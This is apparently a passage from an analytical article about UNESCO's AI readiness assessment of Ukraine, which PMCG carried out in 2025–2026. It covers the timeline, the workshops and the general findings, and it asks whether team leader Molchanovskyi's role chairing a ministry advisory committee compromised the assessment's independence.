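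UNESCO advertised the Ukrainian assessment in July 2025. Its request for proposals, *Organization to complete the RAM and multistakeholder consultation* (2025), sets out the work in stages. The contractor first collects figures and other evidence to answer a standard questionnaire, and writes a diagnostic report on the results. It then consults government, business, universities and civil society, and adds their views in a synthesis report. Finally, it adds policy recommendations, combines everything into a country report and presents the report at a national forum.

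The contract went to Policy and Management Consulting Group (PMCG), a consultancy that has worked in Ukraine since 2017. PMCG assessed Georgia under the same project, with money from the European Commission's department for international partnerships. PMCG's *AI Readiness Country Report for Georgia and Ukraine* gives the contract dates as 3 September 2025 to 27 February 2026.

The Ukrainian assessment began publicly with an event in Kyiv on 12 November 2025. According to PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*, Molchanovskyi, as team leader, explained the objectives, the timetable and the three planned reports. Oleksandr Bornyakov, a deputy minister at the Ministry of Digital Transformation, called the project the country's first nationwide readiness assessment and said he expected its recommendations to help renew state AI policy.

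The workshops followed in Lviv on 12 January 2026, hosted by the city council, and in Kyiv on 15 January. Participants discussed gaps in AI governance, education, the capacity of public bodies, innovation, inclusion and public trust. UNESCO had asked for at least three in-person consultations. PMCG reports only these two workshops, though the November event or a smaller meeting may have counted as the third. PMCG planned workshops in four cities in Georgia, a much smaller country. The war is an obvious reason to hold fewer in Ukraine, but people in the east and south had less chance to take part unless they travelled.

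Molchanovskyi presented the findings at the National AI Readiness Forum in Kyiv on 16 April 2026. This was seven weeks after the contract's listed end date, but it matched UNESCO's schedule, which allowed about five months from the November launch to this stage.

### Strengths, gaps and missing recommendations

PMCG's *Advancing AI Readiness for Resilient Growth in Ukraine* gives the fullest public account of the results, in two sentences. It lists Ukraine's strengths as well-developed digital government, a lively IT industry, "high connectivity" and a growing number of people with AI skills. It lists the weaknesses as the lack of a comprehensive regulatory framework, weak coordination between institutions, too little investment in innovation and too few AI skills in the workforce.

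The findings are so general that they are hard to dispute or use. "High connectivity", for instance, means that people and offices are online, not that Ukraine has the processors to train large models. The growth in talent also needs explaining, because the ministry's draft strategy reports a loss of senior lecturers and doctoral students. Both can be true if new graduates are arriving faster than experienced people are leaving, but that would do little to help a university staff a doctoral programme.

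Molchanovskyi outlined policy recommendations at the forum, but PMCG does not list them. UNESCO's terms required proposals on regulation and other policy reforms, institutional design, and training, with short-term and long-term priorities. The four gaps suggest what the proposals were about, but do not show which body should act, by when or at what cost.

The country report would answer these questions, but no published copy had been found by early December 2026. *Viktor Putrenko participated in the inaugural meeting* (2025), an American University Kyiv news item about one of its professors, says the final version will appear on UNESCO's Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory, a website that collects such assessments.

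The finding on regulation is the closest thing to a public position on the subject from Molchanovskyi. As team leader, he had much more responsibility for this document than one of 30 advisers would, and he presented it himself. Still, a team produced it in UNESCO's format, and its call for a comprehensive framework does not specify how strict the rules should be or how soon companies should have to follow them, which are the points on which the ministry and some businesses differ.

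The assessment's influence on policy is also uncertain. UNESCO wanted it to inform the national AI strategy, but the ministry published its draft strategy on 30 March 2026, 17 days before the forum. Ministries had seats on the project's steering committee, so officials could have seen earlier versions of the findings. They also had time to use the results in the June draft, but no source shows that the findings influenced either draft.

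Participants at the forum discussed what the country lacks. PMCG names speakers from the ministries of education, culture and foreign affairs and from the Ombudsman's Office, but none from the Ministry of Digital Transformation, which has most of the responsibility for AI policy. PMCG's list may be incomplete.

### Was the assessment independent?

Molchanovskyi advised the ministry on AI while leading an assessment of national AI policy, much of which is the ministry's work. This may be a conflict of interest, though none of the sources raises it as a problem.

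A financial conflict is unlikely, because Molchanovskyi is not a ministry employee and the EU funded the assessment through UNESCO. The more realistic concern is that, as a committee chairman, he needs good relations with officials and may hesitate to criticise policies on which his committee advised. The committee is also one of the institutions under review. An assessment of institutional design and coordination should consider whether Ukraine's advisory bodies are useful, so he would have been judging his own committee.

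UNESCO's terms for the lead expert list experience with the relevant government agency as an advantage, and require excellent Ukrainian and English and at least five years of work on the ethics, law or governance of digital technology. Favoring such agency experience makes sense because someone who knows the officials can get data from them more quickly and is more likely to notice when a policy has not been put into practice. Few people in Ukraine meet all the requirements, and many of those who do probably advise the government already.

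The steering committee offers some protection. Its members come from ministries, regulators, academia, companies, civil society groups and international organisations. Its job is to guide the project and validate its main stages. A member from a digital rights group could object if a draft treated surveillance or data protection too lightly. But PMCG convened the committee, so the assessors had a large part in choosing the people who checked their work, and the ministries on it had an interest in a favourable result.

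UNESCO's supervision is more independent of Kyiv. The contractor worked under the head of UNESCO's AI ethics unit, answered UNESCO's questionnaire and followed its report format. These controls make it difficult to omit an awkward subject, but they are less effective against understatement, because staff in Paris cannot easily tell whether a phrase like "weak coordination" is accurate or too mild.

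The published findings do not look like a whitewash, since they fault regulation and coordination, which are largely the government's responsibility. But they are weak evidence of independence, because the ministry was already planning an AI law and had acknowledged similar shortages of money and skills in its March draft. Better evidence would be a finding that the ministry disputes, such as a warning that the state should not be both the main buyer of AI and a builder of its own.

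PMCG could deal with part of the problem by disclosing in the country report that Molchanovskyi chairs the ministry's expert committee. In its accounts of the launch, the workshops and the forum, PMCG introduces him as its team leader or expert and does not mention the chairmanship. UNESCO presumably knew about it, as it was on a British government website when UNESCO advertised the contract.
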